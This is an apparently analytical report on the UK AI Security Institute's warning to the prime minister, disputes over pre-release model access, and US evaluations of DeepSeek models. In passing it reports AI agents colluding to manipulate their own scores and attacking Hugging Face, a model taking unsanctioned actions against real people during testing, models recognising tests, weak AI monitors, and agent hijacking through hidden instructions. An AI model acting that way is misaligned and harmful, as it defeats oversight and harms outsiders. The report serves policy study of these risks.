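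Officials could have found METR's estimate and Anthropic's 26% without AISI. The institute added its judgement that such figures deserved the prime minister's attention. This had some value because a prime minister who heard the figures only from companies seeking investment might have dismissed them as advertising, but the judgement was only as reliable as the companies' figures.

AISI's own tests carry more weight on whether people can still check what the models do. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. By ai-monitor's account, the letter gave several reasons:

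- **Tests.** GPT-6.2 Astra usually recognised a test even though the testers had tried to disguise it. A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a clean result is less reassuring.
- **Written reasoning.** New models increasingly solve complex tasks without writing out their intermediate steps, which leaves less for anyone to inspect.
- **AI monitors.** When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because it accepted the excuses it found there.
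- **Human monitors.** About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at around 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

The letter also described a failure in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test would be that companies can fail to notice what their agents are doing, though one incident isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

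In the conclusion that Burnham read to the committee, the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The sentence gives no probability, so officials could not compare one with a threshold for action, as the government in the earlier defence programme example could. They could still justify measures that were reversible or caused little disruption. A more disruptive measure, such as stopping companies from using AI in research, would need a firmer estimate.

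### What governments would need to measure

The primer from the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers what developers could do about the automation of research and what evidence would help governments and the public track it. AISI says that in 2024 it funded Epoch AI, a research group, to ask AI researchers for predictions about automation and ways to evaluate the relevant abilities. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on how far automation could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* sets out where the experts agreed and disagreed, and what new evidence could help settle the question.

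The figures in the letter show how far governments are from having such evidence. OpenAI's figure counts hours of agent work, while Anthropic's is a share of its research, so officials cannot use them to tell which company is closer to full automation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI had recently proposed another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time, and published the data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a faster fall would suggest faster progress, but it would not show how much of that progress was due to AI.

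According to ai-monitor, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months, including to build the next generation, before any state tester sees them. Companies may never release some of these models. A test at launch can therefore come too late to reveal how a model contributed to its successor. To follow that process, officials would need regular figures from inside the companies, such as the share of research that AI leads and the share of alerts that people read, and independent checks of those figures, but AISI cannot demand either.

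### What Burnham announced

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that people must always keep control of AI systems. He also said the outlook was not "all doom". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his plans the same afternoon.

He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers responsible for both the opportunities and the risks. Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. Burnham wanted the agreement to include four guardrails:

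1. AI systems do what people intend, and people can notice a malfunction and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and criminals and other bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered other countries the institute's expertise and offered AI companies independent evaluations. He asked the companies to be transparent.

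Burnham also announced measures after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. The attack had forced some services offline the week before, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation and asked the department to review the lessons for the rest of government. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, would commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but only to promise a review of whether its rules should cover government services.

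### What the dates allow

The letter is dated 29 November, and Burnham announced his plans the next day, a Monday. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 14:58. The Prime Minister's Office published the plans at 15:14 and the letter at 15:24. A prime minister can create a Cabinet committee in a day, but officials probably needed longer to prepare a proposed international agreement with a name and four principles. Much of the package was therefore probably in draft before 29 November.

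If so, the letter did not cause those parts of it, though AISI may still have done. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had formed his view from conversations "over recent days" with AISI and AI company leaders, so the letter may have put in writing what AISI had already told him. His staff may also have wanted a document he could cite at the hearing, which would make the use of the letter partly symbolic.

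The most serious rival explanation is the influence of the company leaders. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. These calls covered largely the same subjects as the letter. Amodei was also about to publish an essay on what AI legislation should contain, so he had proposals ready if Burnham wanted them.

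Burnham could have heard similar warnings from many other people that month. On 5 November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had told investors it might "imminently" achieve what it defined as dramatically faster progress due to AI. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November. In the week before the letter, the Bank of England drew attention to risks from frontier models.

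The principle of human control was not new either. A group of heads of state had already called for control of frontier models in a joint statement, to which Brakel (2026) responded on 28 September in *We must pressure AI companies*. AISI had published a report in May on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. Before the letter, Burnham had also acknowledged in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. MPs were asking about Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who saw a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years.

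The table compares each announcement with what had happened before the letter.

| Announcement | Earlier event | Could the letter have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | No earlier plan found | Yes, but so could the calls of 28 November |
| Four guardrails | September call by heads of state; October package | It could have influenced the wording |
| Manchester Compact | October promise to make AI central to the G20 presidency | It could have made the plan more ambitious, but Britain had already chosen the G20 |
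| AISI's work on standards | October package; AISI's post that month on technical best practice | At most the timetable |
| AISI's help for other countries | AISI's agreement with Australia in May; British statement with Germany in June | Yes, for the wider offer |
| Investigation and reviews of cyber defences | Attack on the DWP | Very unlikely |
| Amendment to the cyber security bill | October promise to consider strengthening it; attack on the DWP | Unlikely |
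| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | October Budget | No |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Probably months of drafting | Very unlikely |

The attack on the DWP is almost enough to explain the cyber reviews without the letter. A government whose pensions department has just lost some of its services will check its other departments whatever AISI says about self-improvement. The NCSC had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

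The letter is more likely to have influenced the creation of the Cabinet committee than the other decisions. Burnham could create the committee on his own authority, and a warning about the whole course of AI development is a better reason for a permanent committee than a single cyberattack. But this evidence does not show whether he was responding to AISI's advice or to what Amodei and Hassabis told him. The letter had a clearer effect on the hearing, where Burnham presented its conclusion as the judgement of the government's own experts, which he could not have done after only a telephone call with a company.

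### Records that would settle it

Dated drafts of the announcement would be the most useful evidence. If a draft from 25 November already included the Cabinet committee, that would rule out the letter as the cause. AISI's staff might still have suggested the committee in conversation, so an investigator would also need notes of those meetings. If a guardrail was added to the draft on Sunday evening, in words taken from the letter, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that AISI influenced that guardrail.

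It also matters who asked for the letter. If AISI's directors wrote it on their own initiative and Burnham's staff changed their plans after reading it, the warning worked as the institute's founders had hoped. If his staff requested it after they had settled the announcements, it mainly helped him explain them. The notes of Saturday's calls could show whether Amodei or Hassabis proposed any of the measures. None of these records appears to be public.

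### After the hearing

Publishing the letter let members of parliament see advice from AISI that they had struggled to get themselves. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation. After the hearing, Burnham sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter, which his office published that evening as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

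The speech and the committee have not yet changed policy. The guardrails bind nobody unless the G20 countries agree to them and enforce them, and companies were free to refuse Burnham's request for transparency. A parliamentary committee, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, had already asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. The announcements of 30 November did not replace those commitments. Nor did they give AISI a right to examine models that companies use only internally, although the lack of such a right was one of the main gaps the directors had described. ai-monitor argues that rules which apply only when a product goes on sale regulate the end of the process, after companies have gained their advantage in private.

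In the government's defence, the directors were highly uncertain, and a committee chaired by the prime minister could prepare stronger measures while AISI gathers better evidence. But the G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If AI's hacking skill keeps improving at the rate AISI estimated in February, the hacking tasks it can complete will be almost six times as long by then. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also doubted that the prime minister would keep to his timetable, given how his first four months in office had gone.

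The first new advice to the public was about cyberattacks. On 2 December Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". Burnham had planned to speak to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, within days of the hearing. By 5 December there was no public record of that call, of a meeting of the new Cabinet committee or of any new power for AISI.

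## New models withheld from the British institute, September 2026

AISI can warn ministers about a new model only if it has access to the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before the British did. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request. People who think AISI needs legal powers can cite the September release, while those who disagree can point out that the White House reportedly backed down without any change in British law.

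### The missing model

Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, and the company offers it only to vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Anthropic's announcement had described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations", and the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), American organisations similar to the institute received the model, which raised fears of protectionism among US developers.

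The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not explain why the model was missing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. In the same week, however, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which was then OpenAI's most advanced model.

### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The report came two days after President Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Both companies declined to comment,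 and the White House did not reply to questions.

An unnamed senior American official gave Politico two reasons for withholding the models. The government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and the official also said it was "because they're American companies". The policy applied to every new frontier model, according to the official. The security reason would justify a delay until American agencies have found and fixed their own weaknesses. The nationality of the companies will not change, so it could justify making Britain wait for every new model.

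In June, the same White House office and the White House science office had already asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That month the Trump administration also temporarily banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, because the Commerce Department feared that people could bypass the safeguards. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on 26 June that some American companies were regaining access to Mythos 5. AISI was testing the model by July.

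No published legal instrument supports some accounts' description of the September request as an order or a ban, but a company that had been through an export ban in June had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion. *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, an article from The Next Web, describes a similar dispute over the lists of partners who receive models early. The White House called its part in approving the lists voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

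### Who complied

Politico reports that Anthropic appears to have complied. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, goes further, writing that the White House's instruction prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government fits this account. But nobody has published the date of the instruction. If the White House gave it after 1 September, it cannot explain why AISI missed the launch.

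Another possible explanation is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. Anthropic or the White House might have wanted AISI to secure its test environment before receiving a stronger model. Neither has said this publicly, and OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra a month after AISI disclosed the incident. That test is also hard to reconcile with the official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model, unless American agencies had finished testing Astra before AISI began.

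There is less evidence about OpenAI. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these launches and reported that AISI would not get the models. Neither company confirmed this.

### Whether access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration, though the change did not oblige them to. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Telegraph reported that the change also covered Google DeepMind.

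| Model | Launch in 2026 | What is known of AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI tested it in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld, but neither company confirmed it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | No record found of a test before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | AISI tested it without its cyber safeguards and published on 1 December |

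OpenAI was clearly cooperating again by November, if it had ever stopped, because ordinary customers cannot switch off a model's safeguards. The publication date does not show whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations to apply for access to Mythos through its vetting programmes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the models' safety report, discusses tests by METR, the private evaluator. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the company greatly valued its work with AISI and looked forward to continuing it, but she did not say whether that work included testing models before release.

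Outsiders have trouble checking whether AISI is receiving new models because the government does not publish a list of those being tested. In January an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament could therefore miss a future interruption in access unless a journalist or a company revealed it.

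### What a tester can learn from the public version

AISI could still learn a good deal about Mythos 5.1 without Anthropic's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 was open to the public from the first day. Any user could have it search source code for vulnerabilities, so testers could measure that skill directly. They could also try to break Fable 5.1's safeguards, which is the best way to find out how well it resists misuse.

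Anthropic's screening programs block riskier requests. They also block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin. If Fable refuses to take the next step in a simulated attack, testers learn that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have taken that step.

A government needs to know this in case the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. The ability will also spread without theft, because open-weight models catch up within months and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

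The invented defence programme from earlier gives a rough idea of what is at stake. If *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and everything else in the example stays the same, the test is worth

$$V(d) = 140d - 68$$

in millions of pounds, as long as *d* is above about 0.49. Testers who catch 80% of dangerous models provide £44 million of value. Suppose that safeguards hide so much from them that they catch only 50%. Their test is then worth £2 million, and access to the unrestricted version accounts for the other £42 million. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but a moderate loss of sensitivity can clearly destroy most of a test's value.

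### Time and contact with the developer

Testing before release also gives governments time to prepare and developers time to fix what testers find, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5. A company can repair a closed model's safeguards after release, but by then users may already have exploited the gaps.

Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the reported American reversal. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about a fifth in that time. Forty days is also about a third of the four months that defenders may have before an equally skilled model is free to download. The delay probably harmed Britain less than a similar delay before a general release would, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted American users.

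The July incident shows what contact with a developer's staff adds. AISI was testing Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, then its normal practice but no longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A tester with only the public version might never have seen this behaviour, because the safeguards could have stopped the attacks. After AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, Anthropic examined the records of all nine runs, and the two published their analyses on the same day in October. They kept working together on the older model while AISI did not have the newer one.

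In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. AISI had made one of several such disclosures that summer, so its work probably contributed to the change, even though AISI had not seen Mythos 5.1.

Britain's loss from not having access to Mythos 5.1 depends on how much officials could learn from others. They had little need for a second opinion on the model's hacking ability, which Anthropic itself called the strongest of any model it had released. Anthropic's more reassuring claims needed more checking. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It cited METR's tests to support a different claim,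 that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. AISI can draw on secret knowledge of weapons that a private evaluator may not have. American agencies might have shared their results with Britain, but no public record shows that they did.

### Access at the pleasure of others

No British rule required companies to give AISI access to the models withheld in September. The institute needs the companies' consent to test their models, and the companies are subject to a foreign government that can ban their exports. The institute may therefore have no new models to test, even if Britain funds it generously.

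The dependence could also affect what AISI is willing to publish, because an institute that needs a company's permission to see its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the last one. AISI disclosed the July incident despite this, and four weeks later Anthropic launched a model without involving AISI. Nothing on record connects the two events, but staff deciding whether to publish another embarrassing finding would almost certainly notice that the launch followed the disclosure.

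The government says AISI earns its access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling Parliament in June that AISI "is very well respected by developers" and that "that is why it has early access". Developers get free tests by specialists, some of whom have knowledge that the companies lack, and can fix the problems the testers find. The US government also benefits, for example from AISI's joint work with CAISI on Chinese models.

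But the respect that the minister described in June did not get AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1 in September. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan with restoring access. AISI's usefulness may have been his best argument, though no public account records what he told the Americans. The Americans may also have finished their own reviews, in which case the request had ended. Or the administration may have softened its position more generally. Its AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, although Trump had long dismissed calls for binding rules.

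### The debate over legal powers

British ministers once seemed closer to legislating. When an MP asked in March 2025 about giving the institute regulatory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government intended to introduce legislation on the most powerful AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asked again that July about statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, and the House of Lords heard the same answer in October.

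Pressure from parliamentarians grew in 2026. In May the MP Anneliese Dodds raised mandatory vetting of models before release in the Commons, and the minister defended the voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief. In June another parliamentarian asked whether AISI would draw up red lines for AI systems used in Britain and whether the promised AI bill would include them. On 4 September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what confidence the government had in developers' own tests before release and whether the rules on reporting incidents were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

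Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present a more drastic bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill, which would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain. Ministers would also have to track and limit technology that might lead to it. The ban would not by itself have given AISI access to models built in America.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in Parliament's magazine, The House, on 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported American reversal, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose. It credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The withholding of new models in September made that difficulty clearer. Legal powers could guarantee access that AISI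 now has to negotiate, but they could also lead companies and Washington to treat a useful partner as a foreign regulator.

The effect of giving AISI statutory powers would depend on what those powers were. A statute that merely established AISI in law would protect it from a minister who wanted to close it, but would not give it access to any models. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would give companies a strong reason to comply, since they want British customers. It might have secured access to Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but probably not to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company might keep the model out of Britain.

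The best case for legislation is therefore that it could stop companies from selling an untested model to the British public and require them to report incidents. It could not make the United States share a model that it wanted to keep at home, so Britain would still need to be useful to Washington.

Parliament has also found that it depends on companies' consent. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the full version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The company refused on grounds of commercial secrecy, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to keep the report from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for it again by 11 December (Byrne, 2026; both in *METR's Report on Artificial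 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

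## US evaluations of DeepSeek models

DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up known for capable models that cost little to run. Its main models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them on its own cloud servers without the company's consent. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026. In the second, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, though that figure depends heavily on the choice of tests.

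### Who asked for the tests

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center, now called CAISI, to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The center must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, where international competition stands, and whether adversaries' AI systems contain security vulnerabilities or spread foreign influence. CAISI says it works on evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, among others.

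Congress took an interest in DeepSeek before the center did. In April 2025, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the company a profound threat to national security. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's app sent data to China, that its model covertly censored information, and that the company appeared to have built the model with stolen American technology. It also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who rejected claims of an 18-month American lead and estimated the lead at about three months.

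The size of the lead matters for export controls and affects how long hospitals and power companies have to prepare for a new hacking skill. More than a year after the committee's report, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) still described China's progress as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security and said industry confusion over how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations.

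### The first evaluation, September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's most capable model, on almost every performance test. The difference was largest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, the best American model scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

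Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, the evaluation found that one American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a task.

The security results were the most alarming. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might read a message telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.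 When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results matter most to a company that wants to build a product on a DeepSeek model. They matter less for stopping criminals, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

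CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It has since expanded its set of political questions, so the censorship scores in its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, are not comparable with these. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

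The evaluation's published key findings do not cover the committee's allegation that the app sent data to China. On security and censorship, they supported what critics of DeepSeek already believed. Axios quoted one reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models. Such readers could now cite figures for a view they already held.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the work in openly hostile terms, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A testing body whose minister talks this way has a motive to find faults, just as a developer has a motive to hide them, so readers in other countries have reason to discount its results.

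However, CAISI's choice of comparisons is evidence against deliberate bias. It used DeepSeek's most capable model to compare performance and its most secure one to compare security, which gave the company its best chance on each. It also reported DeepSeek's rapid growth. The finding on cost is easier to criticize because it rests on a single inexpensive American model, and CAISI's next evaluation reversed it.

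### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. This time it reported only on capability and cost. It chose its nine benchmarks, which cover five domains, before it saw the results, so that it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning that the questions were not public and V4 should not have trained on the answers. One is PortBench, which CAISI built. A model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score depends on how many hidden checks the new version passes. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means that a few outsiders may have seen the tasks.

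| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
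| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

To make sure it was running the model properly, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hacking score is less reliable than the others because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the full score from those.

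### How the scoring model works

CAISI combined results from these benchmarks and several older ones into a single ability score for each model, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It borrowed the method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A candidate who answers only easy questions may get more of them right than a better candidate who answers only hard ones. Item response theory corrects for this by estimating the candidates' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

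In CAISI's version, each AI model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

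$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$$

When two AI models attempt the same task, the task's difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds of success. The better model's odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task.

CAISI converts ability into points on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. It gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. On any given task, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore higher by a factor of

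$$3^{(1260 - 800)/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 and its chance of success is 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. The same factor has a smaller effect on tasks that V4 nearly always solves:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each of the two ability scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the factor could be from about 10 to 16. The stated scale is also slightly rounded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July evaluation of another Chinese model, equates 400 points with a factor of ten, which would make GPT-5.5's advantage about 14. Its chance of success on the middle task would still be about 93%.

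Differences between overall benchmark scores understate GPT-5.5's advantage on each task, because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of solving a single task, while GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench and V4's 44% differ in odds by a factor of only about 4.5. If V4 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%. By the table, GPT-5.5 would average about 79%, which is only about four times V4's odds.

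The model's main weakness is that it gives each AI system a single ability score. A system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well. CAISI chose this version because it was simple and predicted results well.

### Where the eight months come from

CAISI plotted each model's ability against its release date to convert the difference in scores into months. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trend lines for the best public US and Chinese models were also roughly eight months apart.

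Statistical error in V4's score barely changes this figure. If GPT-5's score should also be about 800 points, the American frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks in either direction.

The choice of tests makes far more difference. DeepSeek reported benchmark results that put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's results in science and mathematics are consistent with this, since V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four tests and came within a point of it on the fifth, GPQA-Diamond. But V4 fell well behind Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges (32% against 46%), PortBench (44% against 60%) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%).

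CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so abstract reasoning, with one of the nine tests, counted as much as mathematics, with three. A different weighting would give a different number of months. No weighting is correct for every purpose, and a score that is one-fifth high school mathematics is of little use to an official worried about cyberattacks.

One explanation for the pattern is contamination. Questions from public benchmarks circulate online, and a model trained on them can recall answers it could not have worked out. The two software tests seem to support this. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in open-source programs, but 16 points behind on the private PortBench. The 16-point gap is probably not due to chance. CAISI later gave V4's PortBench score a standard error of 5.4 points. If Opus 4.6's was about 4, like that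 of its successor Opus 4.8, the gap is 2.4 times the combined standard error.

But an American model, GPT-5.4 mini, had a similar pattern of scores, with 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench, compared with V4's 74% and 44%. The two also tied on the hacking challenges, which CAISI described in July as a public benchmark. So contamination, or at least a kind peculiar to DeepSeek, is not needed to explain V4's drop on PortBench, which may be a harder test. Public tests of knowledge and school mathematics have also become too easy to separate good models, as on PUMaC, where every score was above 90%.

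CAISI's results therefore show that V4 was weaker than its public scores suggested, but not how much of the difference came from V4 having seen the questions in training. A set of unpublished science questions as hard as GPQA-Diamond would be a better test. If V4's score fell much more than Opus 4.6's on those questions, contamination would be the likely reason.

### Other estimates of the gap

DeepSeek estimated that its models were three to six months behind the frontier, and outsiders have estimated that Chinese models lag by about seven months. The two governments' institutes have each published further figures, based on different models and skills.

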